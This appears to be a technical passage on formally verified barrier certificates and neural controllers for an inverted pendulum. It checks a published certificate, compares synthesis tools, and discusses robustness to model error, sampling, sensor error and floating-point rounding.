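| (0.209, 0.209) | worst corner of the starting box | −0.015 | at most 0 |
| (0.524, 0) | edge of the safe box, leaning one way | 0.268 | above 0 beyond the edge |
| (−0.524, 0) | edge of the safe box, leaning the other way | 0.111 | above 0 beyond the edge |
| (0, −0.524) | edge of the safe box, upright but swinging | 0.021 | above 0 beyond the edge |

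The signs are correct in every row. The zero level set is not symmetric, although the problem is. At rest, the certified set reaches from −21 degrees to 17 degrees, and an upright rod may swing at up to 26 degrees per second in one direction but only 19 in the other.

The controller turns out to be simpler than it looks. Multiplied out, it is

u = −0.571 − 9.963x1 + 4.906x1² − 24.07x2 + 35.97x2²

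The trained network acts as a spring, a strong brake, two quadratic corrections and a constant push. The spring, at 9.963, barely exceeds the pull of gravity, at 9.8, and the constant push of −0.571 tips the rod to the negative side. The rod comes to rest where gravity and the controller balance, at x1 = −0.31, a lean of almost 18 degrees. This is the only resting state in the certified set. The brake acts at every velocity that occurs in the set, which rules out endless swinging, so every trajectory that stays in the set settles at that lean. The controller is safe by the definition in use, but it does not balance the rod upright.

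It also needs a strong motor. For an upright rod swinging at −26 degrees per second, on the edge of the certified set, u is about 18 radians per second squared. That is nearly twice the limit of 10 in the invariant-set version, which otherwise has the same constants and safe box. B would still fall quickly at that state with u limited to 10, so the barrier might still work under that limit, but the published proof covers only the formula without the limit. The rule from Zhu and colleagues never needs more than 6.7 on the ellipse that certifies it.

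The flow condition holds easily on most of the boundary. At its top and bottom, where the upright rod swings fastest, B falls at 3.4 and 6.4 per second. The weak spot is the left tip, at (−0.366, 0), where the rod is momentarily still:

1. Since x2 = 0, the angle is not changing, and B can change only through the velocity.
2. The slope of B in the velocity direction is −0.0030.
3. Gravity contributes −3.507 to the acceleration and the controller +3.732, which leaves 0.225.
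4. The Lie derivative is −0.0030 × 0.225, or about −0.0007.

Nearby, at a velocity of −0.002, it rises to about −0.0005. The rate of decrease is at least 0.105 per second everywhere on the boundary of the first hand-built ellipse, which has constant 0.19.

With a margin this thin, the solver's precision matters. Wooding and colleagues used δ = 0.001 for dReal in another problem. At that setting, the left tip satisfies the weakened query, so dReal could validly have returned it as a counterexample. KAN4CBC's paper does not give its δ. The solver returned "unsat", which is a proof for any δ, but only for the coefficients it was given.

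If those coefficients had more decimals than the paper prints, the proof does not cover the printed formulas. Rounding can change each coefficient by up to 0.0005. Raising 0.63 and 0.491 by that amount and lowering 0.468 and 0.49 by the same amount makes the Lie derivative positive near the left tip, at about +0.0001. The rod would probably still be safe, because the left tip is 9 degrees inside the limit and the controller is already pulling the rod back towards its resting lean. But B would no longer be a barrier certificate, so an engineer who copies the printed formulas should run the solver on them again.

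## Which tools solve the pendulum, and what does the comparison show?

A quadratic barrier and a linear controller are enough for the pendulum, so it is mainly useful for comparing how quickly and reliably synthesis tools find a certificate by themselves. *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* compares three tools on the same pendulum. Fossil 2.0 proved a controller safe in 61.19 seconds, and KAN4CBC, the spline tool, did so in 199.54 seconds. The third tool, nncontroller, found nothing within the one-hour limit.

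### The test on eight systems

All three tools ran on the same desktop, which had an AMD Ryzen 5 5600G processor and 16 GB of memory. They received the same number of samples and networks of the same shape, which for the pendulum were 1,296 samples and [2, 5, 1]. KAN4CBC learned its activation functions, while Fossil had to use the sigmoid and nncontroller had to use its own Bent-ReLU.

The comparison covered seven more systems, with up to nine variables. The table gives the total time in seconds and, in brackets, the number of rounds of training and proof. A dash means the tool did not succeed within the hour.

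| System | Shape | Fossil 2.0 | nncontroller | KAN4CBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | [2, 5, 1] | 61.19 (41) | – | 199.54 (1) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | [3, 5, 1] | 95.54 (41) | 84.19 (8) | 131.52 (3) |
| Unicycle | [4, 5, 1] | – | – | 1,220.77 (50) |
| Four variables | [4, 3, 1] | 173.23 (10) | – | 151.07 (2) |
| Five variables | [5, 2, 1] | – | – | 2,605.63 (187) |
| Six variables | [6, 2, 1] | – | – | 414.17 (2) |
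| Seven variables | [7, 2, 1] | – | – | 121.32 (2) |
| Nine variables | [9, 1, 1] | – | – | 1,363.33 (2) |

KAN4CBC solved all eight systems, Fossil three and nncontroller one. nncontroller's only success was the aircraft problem, in which every controller is safe.

On the pendulum, KAN4CBC took 3.3 times as long as Fossil, and both tools spent almost all of their time on training. KAN4CBC trained once, for 199.41 seconds, and its solver took 0.13 seconds. Fossil trained 41 times, for about 1.5 seconds each time, and its solver took 0.09 seconds. The number of training rounds therefore doesn't show which tool did less work. KAN4CBC's developers attribute its slower result to B-splines, which are harder to train than an ordinary network on a small system.

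The pendulum therefore cannot test the main argument for KAN4CBC, that pruning and short formulas speed up the proof. Results on the other two systems that Fossil solved do support it. On the aircraft problem, the solver took 1.44 seconds on KAN4CBC's formulas, 31.87 on Fossil's networks and 70.17 on nncontroller's. On the four-variable system, it took 1.21 seconds for KAN4CBC and 152.69 for Fossil. But KAN4CBC took so long to train that its total time was only 13 percent shorter than Fossil's on the four-variable system and was 38 percent longer on the aircraft problem. The developers' conclusion that KAN4CBC is faster in most cases thus depends on the five systems where both rivals ran out of time.

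### Equal shape is not equal capacity

Networks of the same shape can differ greatly in what they can represent. On the pendulum, each KAN had 150 trainable parameters, while an ordinary network of the same shape had 21. For the nine-variable system, the counts were 100 and 12.

An ordinary hidden neuron responds to a single weighted sum of the variables. If the network has only one such neuron, as in the nine-variable test, B depends only on that sum, and with a sigmoid its zero level set can only be a flat plane. With two neurons and six variables, B does not change along four independent directions. Neither barrier can enclose a region, so if the unsafe set surrounds the safe box on every side, as it does for the pendulum, no choice of weights meets the conditions and more training would not help.

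A KAN with one hidden node does not have this restriction. The node sums nine learned functions, one for each variable. If each is a square, the zero level set is a closed surface around the initial set.

The paper gives the initial and unsafe sets only for the pendulum and the aircraft, so readers cannot tell which of Fossil's failures were unavoidable. Fossil solved the four-variable system with three neurons. With fewer neurons than variables, its barrier is constant along at least one direction, so the unsafe set in that system does not surround the initial set. The unicycle has four variables and Fossil used five neurons, so this argument does not explain Fossil's failure there. But for the systems with five or more variables, the test mostly shows what one or two sigmoid neurons can do.

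Fossil's users are free to choose more neurons, and with ten of them Edwards and colleagues solved an eight-variable system in most runs.

Giving the networks equal shapes is reasonable because the comparison was meant to test learned activation functions against fixed ones, and keeping the layers and nodes the same isolates that difference. Matching the number of parameters instead would probably have hurt Fossil. An ordinary network needs 37 hidden neurons to have about 150 parameters on the pendulum, and Wang and colleagues could not prove a pendulum barrier of about that size with an SMT solver. KAN4CBC avoids this problem because the solver never receives the 150 parameters, and the published pendulum barrier has only ten constants.

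Both rules for matching networks therefore favour KAN4CBC, for different reasons. Letting each tool use the network size that suits it best would be more informative.

### Why nncontroller's failure proves little

Zhao and colleagues never used the configuration that failed. All their barriers had ten hidden neurons, twice as many as in the comparison. They also split their samples into 4,096 batches. The comparison had only 1,296 samples, so it must have used different training settings, which the KAN4CBC paper does not report.

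The tolerances matter too. Zhao and colleagues raised two of them, including the flow tolerance to 0.02, to get a pair of pendulum networks that passed the proof. KAN4CBC ran with every tolerance at 0. Its developers do not say whether they raised the tolerances for nncontroller.

Zhao and colleagues, using their own settings, solved a pendulum with a much narrower gap between the initial set and the unsafe set. Training took 219 seconds on average over five runs on a laptop, and the proof took 15 seconds. It is unclear whether the training times include the extra training after the tolerances were raised.

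Their certificate very likely solves KAN4CBC's pendulum as well:

1. Their initial box, ±20 degrees, contains KAN4CBC's, ±12 degrees, so B is at or below 0 on the smaller box.
2. Their unsafe frame runs from 30 to 90 degrees and contains KAN4CBC's, which runs from 30 to 45, so B is positive on the smaller frame.
3. The zero level set lies inside the 30-degree box in both problems. The gravity terms there differ by at most 0.0033 radians per second squared.

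The difference in gravity can change the Lie derivative by at most 0.0033 times the slope of B in the velocity direction. The trained networks had a margin of 0.02 at the samples, so the certificate also holds for the other gravity value unless that slope is greater than about 6 or the margin shrinks sharply between samples. nncontroller can therefore almost certainly find a certificate for the pendulum it failed on if it uses the settings from its own paper.

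The one-hour limit also disadvantages tools that spend most of their time on proofs. On the abstract system with three variables, the solver took 6,071 seconds to verify nncontroller's networks. That successful run is over the limit, so it would have counted as a failure in the KAN4CBC comparison.

nncontroller's run times don't include the time an engineer spends raising tolerances by hand. KAN4CBC used the same grid size, degree and tolerances for all eight systems, but the number of hidden nodes varied from five down to one, and the paper does not explain how the developers chose it. If they tried several network shapes for each system, KAN4CBC's time should include that search too.

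### What random starting weights do to the times

Training starts from random weights, so the same tool can take very different times on the same problem. Zhao and colleagues' five runs on the pendulum took 44, 112, 169, 293 and 478 seconds. Fossil's successful runs on a system with three variables and one input took between 1.65 and 53.94 seconds.

The KAN4CBC comparison gives one time for each tool and system, without the number of runs or the spread. Given variation of this size, the factor of 3.3 between Fossil and KAN4CBC on the pendulum is weak evidence about which is usually faster there. KAN4CBC's 22-second lead on the four-variable system is even weaker evidence.

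The number of rounds allowed also affects which tools succeed. Fossil stops after ten rounds by default, and Edwards and colleagues allowed 25 in their barrier tests. Fossil needed 41 on the pendulum, so the KAN4CBC comparison must have used a higher limit. With a limit of 25, this run would have failed, so on this point the comparison favored Fossil.

The choice of activation function was less generous. Fossil also offers neurons that square their input and linear controllers, and with them it could represent a certificate that is already known. The barrier

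B = (x1 + 0.1x2)² + 0.99x2² − 0.27

needs only two square neurons and a constant. Together with the linear rule u = −12.05x1 − 5.87x2, it meets all three conditions on KAN4CBC's pendulum. This does not guarantee that training would find it, but with the sigmoid Fossil could not represent it exactly at all.

Edwards and colleagues report their own pendulum test, which Fossil solved in 50 seconds with linear controllers. That time is not comparable with the 61 seconds above. The task was harder because the rod also had to reach a small box around the upright position and then stay near it, which requires two certificate functions. But a second control input acted directly on the angle, which made the task easier because a controller could turn the rod back at the edge of the box even if it was moving outward.

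### Ten runs on thirteen systems

Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their set-based training with three tools on 13 systems, repeating every test with ten different sets of starting weights. The tools were Fossil; SynNBC, which trains networks and checks them with sums of squares; and PRoTECT, which searches for polynomial barriers directly. None of the systems is an inverted pendulum or has a controller to train, although four contain oscillators with a sine term like that of a hanging pendulum.

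| Tool | Systems solved in all ten runs | Systems solved in some runs |
|---|---|---|
| Set-based training | 13 | 0 |
| Fossil | 10 | 3 (70, 80 and 90 percent of runs) |
| PRoTECT | 6 | 0 |
| SynNBC | 5 | 0 |

SynNBC and PRoTECT accept only polynomial equations. They could attempt nncontroller's pendulum, with its polynomial version of gravity, but not KAN4CBC's, with its sine.

Set-based training was faster than Fossil on nine systems and slower on four. Its largest lead was on a linear system with eight variables, where it averaged 1.0 second and Fossil averaged 47.7. Fossil's largest lead was on the system with an exponential term, where it averaged 0.1 seconds and set-based training averaged 19. Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe Fossil as consistently slower, which their figures do not support.

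Fossil ran on a different machine because it would not install on the one used for the paper's own method. The other machine had a faster processor, which should have helped Fossil. Tuning is a bigger concern, because the learning rate, the number of layers and the way the domain is split were set separately for each system. The perfect success rate therefore describes the paper's method after tuning.

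The results also suggest that more variables don't necessarily make a problem harder. For all six systems with four or more variables, set-based training used a network with a single linear layer, so the barrier was a flat plane. Fossil solved the nine-variable system in every run, in 1.6 seconds on average. KAN4CBC took 121 seconds for seven variables but 2,606 for five. The shape of the required barrier seems to matter more than the number of variables, though the need for a controller may also play a part.

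### Share of the boundary

Tools that check a finished candidate often report how much of it they could prove. Zhang and colleagues compared LightCROWN with plain CROWN and the older branch-and-bound method (BBV) on a pendulum barrier with six hidden neurons. They cut the state space into 600 by 600 cells and counted the boundary cells on which each method proved the flow condition. These are the results for the weakest form of the condition:

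| Method | Ordinary training | Training on difficult states |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 91.1% in 62 s | 99.2% in 28 s |
| LightCROWN | 91.1% in 62 s | 99.3% in 27 s |
| BBV | 90.8% in 35 s | 99.2% in 48 s |

On the pendulum, how the candidate is trained matters far more than which method checks it. Changing the training raised the share by about eight percentage points, while changing the method moved it by at most 0.3. The training also changed the order of the running times, with BBV the fastest after ordinary training and the slowest after training on difficult states.

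If the boundary spans half of the grid in both directions, it passes through about 1,200 cells, so even if 99.3 percent of them are proved, about eight are not. LightCROWN's own procedure reports "unsafe" if any cell still fails after the maximum number of splits. A high share helps an engineer decide where to add training samples, but it is not comparable with the successes of KAN4CBC or Fossil, which are complete proofs.

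*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* makes better use of a partly correct candidate. Its algorithm finds the states where the trained network meets the flow condition, then looks for a connected piece of the network's safe side that lies entirely among those states. In discrete time, a trajectory could jump from this piece to another, so the algorithm also checks that one step cannot reach any other piece. The algorithm may fail to find a suitable piece, but if it succeeds, the result is a smaller region with a full guarantee.

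### Certified area

The size of the proved region can also be a measure of quality, as it was for Wang and colleagues. A larger region gives the machine more room to move before anyone has to intervene.

For KAN4CBC's pendulum, the areas follow from the published formulas and the barriers built by hand:

| Barrier | Controller | Share of the 30-degree box |
|---|---|---|
| KAN4CBC's published barrier | KAN4CBC's formula | 37% |
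| Ellipse with constant 0.19 | hand-written rule that cancels gravity | 49% |
| Quadratic with constant 0.27 | −12.05x1 − 5.87x2 | 78% |

The region KAN4CBC certified is 2.3 times as large as the initial box, but less than half as large as the region the simple quadratic certifies with a linear rule. The linear rule also needs a much weaker motor. KAN4CBC's loss does not reward size, so the smaller region does not mean the method failed by its own standard. But reporting only whether a tool succeeded and how long it took does not show this difference.

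A larger region usually comes closer to the unsafe set, so small errors in the equations matter more. The largest possible region also depends on the motor, so areas are comparable only for the same motor limit. KAN4CBC does not give a motor limit for its problem.

### A fair comparison on the pendulum

A fair test would give every tool the same published equations, boxes and motor limits. It would use both KAN4CBC's boxes and nncontroller's narrower ones, because a tool that succeeds only when the gap is wide is less useful. Each tool would run with its best settings instead of a common shape, and the testers would allow equal tuning time and include it in the results. In practice, each tool's developers could choose settings on one pendulum, and the testers could run them unchanged on another.

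Ten runs per tool would be a minimum. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 74 percent, because a tool with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The reported time should include failed runs. Edwards and colleagues average only the successful ones, which makes a tool that often fails look faster than it is. If a tool succeeds in 70 percent of its runs, a user needs 1.4 attempts on average, and the failed attempts may be the longest.

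Every candidate would also have to pass the same final check, run by one solver at a stated precision. The check should cover the exact controller that would run on the machine, and the constants should be published to enough decimals for others to repeat the proof.

The results would list the success rate, the spread of total times and the certified area side by side, because a tool can improve one by worsening another. For example, it can raise its success rate by training longer, or save time by certifying only a small region.

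The list should also include the quadratic barrier with a linear controller. Polynomial tools could search for it on the version with polynomial gravity, and an engineer can check it by hand on either version. On the pendulum, a learned certificate that takes three minutes to train and covers half the area has no advantage over this baseline.

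## What does a proved certificate leave unproved about the real machine?

A solver's proof is about equations, and it applies to a physical pendulum only under four assumptions: the equations describe the machine exactly, the torque responds to the state at every instant, the controller knows the true state, and the computer runs the function that the solver checked. No real machine meets any of these exactly. On the pendulum, each failure amounts to an error in the angular acceleration, so an engineer can add the errors and compare the total with the largest error for which the certificate still holds.

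### How much error the ellipse tolerates

Let d be the difference between the rod's actual angular acceleration and the one in the model. For a pendulum of 1 kilogram and 1 metre, d in radians per second squared equals the torque error in newton metres. Under the hand-written controller, d enters the Lie derivative of the ellipse with constant 0.19 just as the controller error did earlier:

−(x1² + x2²) + (x1 + 2x2) · d

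The earlier estimate of the tolerance, 0.12, combined the smallest value of x1² + x2² with the largest value of x1 + 2x2, but these occur at different states. The exact limit is 0.154, the smallest value of (x1² + x2²) / |x1 + 2x2| on the ellipse. It occurs when the pendulum leans 12 degrees and is falling at 15 degrees per second.

The tolerance is about 3 percent of the 4.9 that gravity produces at 30 degrees. The certificate still holds if the motor delivers 5 percent less torque than the controller commands, but not if it delivers 6 percent less. KAN4CBC's published pair has an even smaller tolerance. With the printed coefficients, an error of 0.08 that pushes the rod outward makes the Lie derivative positive near the left tip of the certified set.

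A change to the controller can raise the tolerance. Add −5(x1 + 2x2) to the hand-written rule, which gives

u = −9.8 sin(x1) − 6x1 − 11x2

The slope of B in the velocity direction is x1 + 2x2, so the extra torque always pushes B down. The Lie derivative gains the term −5(x1 + 2x2)². This term and the error term together add at most d²/20 to the derivative, and x1² + x2² is at least 0.105 on the ellipse, so the certificate now holds for errors up to 1.45. The largest input on the ellipse rises from about 4 to 6.3, still within a motor limit of 10.

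### Training for robustness

The conditions on a learned certificate can allow for error in the model's predictions. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) requires the certificate function to fall by a fixed amount at each discrete time step, even if the next state is anywhere within a distance δ of the model's prediction. If the function falls by ε at the predicted state and its slope is at most L, it still falls after any error smaller than ε/L. One training method therefore limits the slope. Another searches for the worst nearby state during training and penalises the function there.

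Their pendulum starts within 17 degrees of upright and must reach a smaller box, within 11 degrees, without entering two patches where it leans beyond 34 degrees and is still falling. The proof covers the motion only until the rod first reaches the smaller box. Ordinary training gave a proved δ of 0.0015, and training with a slope limit of 3 gave 0.0084. Since each step lasts 0.05 seconds, 0.0084 corresponds to an acceleration error of about 0.17, or 2 percent of the acceleration due to gravity at 30 degrees in their model. This is close to the error that the ellipse tolerates without any training for robustness.

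The improvement also looks smaller over repeated trials. Across five trials, the tolerance averaged 0.0042 with ordinary training, 0.0072 with the slope limit and 0.0081 with the search for bad states, so robust training roughly doubled it. In simulations with errors of 0.01 chosen to do the most harm, the share of successful runs rose from 39 percent with ordinary training to 70 percent with the slope limit and 89 percent with the search. Random errors five times as large caused no failures with any method, which suggests that tests with random noise are a poor check on robustness.

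*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds friction and a periodic torque of 0.1 newton metres to the pendulum. On the ellipse these errors total at most 0.148, just inside its tolerance. The paper's learned function certifies a much larger region than a linear quadratic regulator. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) bounds how strongly a torque disturbance affects the pendulum, a different property from avoiding an unsafe set. Training the controller and certificate together enlarged the proved region by half.

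*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) trains against simulated disturbances and, in an empirical comparison, nearly recovers the largest set that a motor with limited torque can keep safe. The comparison also includes a barrier from earlier work that becomes invalid under the torque limit, so a tolerance calculation has to include that limit too.

### Replacing the model with data

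If the equations are uncertain, a certificate can rest on measurements instead, but it then needs other assumptions. The boxes of KAN4CBC's pendulum already appear in the 2023 paper by Anand and Zamani, with a motor limit of 10 and steps of 0.01 seconds. Their method treats the equations as unknown and applies the earlier argument about margins on a grid to all three conditions:

1. Place samples so densely that every state in the domain is within 0.00016 of one.
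2. Train the barrier and controller until every sample meets its conditions with a margin of 0.00076.
3. Bound how fast the expressions in the conditions can change between samples. The barrier's slope is at most 2 and the controller's at most 22. The next state changes by at most 1.1 times a change in the state and 0.01 times a change in the input. Together these give 2 × (1.1 + 22 × 0.01 + 1) = 4.64.
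4. Multiply the distance by this bound. The result, 0.00074, is below the margin, so the conditions also hold between samples.

The method assumes that the machine's two constants, 1.1 and 0.01, are known. Anand and Zamani note that they can be estimated from data, but an estimate that is too low would invalidate the proof. Strong and colleagues assume a known constant of the same kind. Covering the pendulum's domain this densely takes about 48 million samples, and a four-variable domain of the same width would take about 9 × 10¹⁵.

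A safe pendulum also cannot meet the third condition with a margin everywhere, because B cannot fall by a fixed amount at every step forever while the state stays in a bounded region. Anand and Zamani suggest leaving out the samples near a resting state, where this difficulty arises. The proof then needs a separate argument for the omitted region, for example that B is too far below 0 there for one step to reach the boundary.

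Wooding and colleagues need far fewer measurements, only five states for their pendulum, if their list of possible terms is complete and the data are noise-free. Noise matters because the method infers acceleration from changes in velocity. If two velocity readings 0.01 seconds apart are each off by 0.001 radians per second, the inferred acceleration can be off by 0.2 radians per second squared, more than the ellipse tolerates.

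The pendulum is an easy test. In the printed equations, the controller more than cancels the friction, and the velocity grows by about 90 percent per step. Every permitted start has a velocity between −1.5 and −1, so the state leaves the domain within two steps, moving away from the unsafe set, which lies at positive velocities. The test supports the claim that the method can recover equations from data, but the controller never balances the pendulum.

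The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares data-driven methods by their assumptions and by the guarantees they give for states outside the data. Both matter when choosing a method, because "unknown dynamics" can mean that only the coefficients are unknown or that almost nothing about the machine is known.

### Torque that changes only at intervals

A digital controller reads the state, computes a torque and holds it until the next update. The rod keeps moving between updates, so the torque is based on an earlier state. The continuous-time proof does not cover this delay, but the tolerance calculation can.

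Inside the ellipse, the output of the original hand-written rule changes by at most 5.0 per second, so a torque held for T seconds is wrong by at most 5.0T. This error stays below the tolerance of 0.154 if T is at most 0.03 seconds, so about 33 updates per second are enough when there are no other errors. The stronger rule's output changes by up to 62 per second, so it needs an update at least every 0.023 seconds despite its larger tolerance.

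A safety filter has less margin because it may choose an input that makes the Lie derivative of B exactly 0 at the boundary. At the boundary state x1 = 0.3, x2 = 0.128, for example, it can choose u = −3.13. If it holds that torque, the torque from gravity changes as the rod moves, and B starts to rise. B is about 0.00003 after 0.01 seconds and about 0.003 after 0.1 seconds. These violations are small, but they mean the set is no longer invariant.

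Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin to the filter's inequality. One of their versions is

L_f B + L_g B · u ≤ −(γ/T)B − (T/2)η

where γ is between 0 and 1 and η bounds the second derivative of B until the next update. Suppose that B starts at B0 ≤ 0. After a time τ, no longer than T, the inequality gives

B ≤ (1 − γτ/T)B0 + (η/2)τ(τ − T)

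Neither term can be positive, so B stays at or below 0 throughout the interval, not just at its end. This margin is provably at most half as large as one based on the steepest slopes. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, controllers using the new conditions completed tasks that a controller using an older condition could not.

The margin can still be very cautious, because keeping the inequality linear in u requires η to cover every admissible input, including ones the filter would never choose. For the ellipse and a motor limit of 10, η is about 385 at the boundary states where the motor has no effect on B. The Lie derivative there is −0.19, so the inequality holds only if T is below about 0.001 seconds. Many motors can handle a thousand updates per second, but that is 30 times the rate the hand-written rule needs.

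*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) computes a local margin at each update to reduce this caution. Its guarantee holds only if the filter finds an admissible input every time.

Two other remedies work with the change over a whole interval:

- *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the barrier at successive updates and requires a margin at least as large as its steepest slope times the machine's top speed times T. This covers the motion between updates.
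- *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts a slightly larger invariant set when the error from holding the input is small. The ellipse has room for this, since its constant could grow from 0.19 to 0.2284 before it touched the unsafe set.

A discrete-time certificate accounts for the torque being held between updates, but an ordinary one covers only the update times. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) points out that brief safety violations can occur between them, and uses a robust form of the zero-order condition. The discrete model may also be inexact. For example, Zhu and colleagues use Euler's method, which ignores changes in acceleration during a step. Measurements from the real machine avoid this error because they record where it was at the next update.

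### A state the controller has to estimate

Sensors only estimate the state. For the original hand-written rule, an angle error of e radians changes the torque by at most 10.8e, so the ellipse tolerates an angle error of about 0.8 degrees if there are no other errors. The stronger rule tolerates about 5 degrees.

In practice the errors share one allowance. The table gives worst-case acceleration errors for both rules on the same ellipse.

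| | Original rule | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total the certificate tolerates | 0.154 | 1.45 |
| Torque held for 0.01 seconds | 0.050 | 0.62 |
| Angle wrong by up to 0.5 degrees | 0.094 | 0.14 |
| Left for errors in the model | 0.010 | 0.69 |

The original rule can tolerate each error separately, but half a degree of sensor error and 100 updates per second together use up nearly all of its margin. The stronger rule leaves room for a model error of about 14 percent of gravity at 30 degrees. Adding the worst cases is pessimistic, since they rarely occur together and in the same direction, but it keeps the guarantee.

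For filters, *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) requires a single input that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. This adds two terms to the inequality, a fixed allowance and one that grows with the size of the input. At the estimated state (0.3, 0.1), the filter for the ellipse needs an input of −3.07 if the estimate is exact. If the estimate may be off by 0.01, about half a degree, the filter has to brake harder, with an input of about −3.5.

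*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most robust versions of the barrier inequality still assume access to the true state, and that the measurement-robust version needs a known bound on the error in the state estimate. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the measurement-robust version in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) on a Segway, an inverted pendulum on wheels, with a stereo camera estimating its state. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) applies learning to the same problem. A successful hardware test cannot establish that the assumed error bound always holds. A camera's error may grow in poor light, so the bound has to cover the conditions in which the machine will run.

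### The code and the solver

The proof treats a network as a function on real numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructed images that exploit this difference to violate the guarantees of neural network verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that the order in which hardware performs additions can change the output. An attacker could design a network that behaves differently on particular hardware, and a verifier that checks only the theoretical network would miss this behavior, even at higher precision.

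For a pendulum controller with a handful of neurons and no attacker, ordinary rounding is a minor concern. Standard 32-bit numbers have a relative error of about 0.00000006, so the output should be wrong by roughly a millionth, far below the original rule's tolerance of 0.154. But an output with only 256 levels between −10 and 10 can be wrong by 0.04, a quarter of that tolerance. Either the proof has to cover the rounded controller, or the error budget has to include the difference.

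*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes the first route and checks the network as a C program, which also covers details that common network file formats leave out. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) bounds the rounding error in both the network and the program that certifies it. Its theory is formalised in the Rocq proof assistant but excludes hardware that departs from standard floating-point rules.

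A barrier can be invalid even when the code that computes its derivatives is correct. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) presents a compiler that turns a trained barrier into code for its derivatives. On one test problem, no admissible input met the barrier's condition at 1,797 of 25,036 grid points, or 7 percent. The paper states that the experiment tests the derivatives and does not establish safety.

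The solver may also contain errors, so an "unsat" answer from dReal is a proof only if dReal works correctly. A polynomial identity that anyone can check by multiplying it out avoids that dependence, as does a proof in Lean. Cao and colleagues mention a 2018 Rocq proof of stability for an inverted-pendulum controller, so machine-checked proofs are possible for this kind of system. In their own tool, the results from SMT solvers still depend on those solvers being correct.

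### The unsafe set is a choice

Better models, faster updates and checked code all help to establish that the machine stays out of X_U, but not that X_U contains everything harmful. Zhu and colleagues set the limit at 90 degrees and KAN4CBC's developers set it at 30, and a solver accepts either value. If the rod hits a shelf at 25 degrees, both proofs can be correct without ruling out the collision.

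An unsafe set can also restrict only the variables in the model. KAN4CBC's controller settles at a lean of almost 18 degrees, which is harmless for a rod on a fixed motor. A Segway holding that lean would have to keep accelerating at about 3 metres per second squared. A safety condition on angle and angular velocity alone would permit this, because neither variable gives the Segway's speed.
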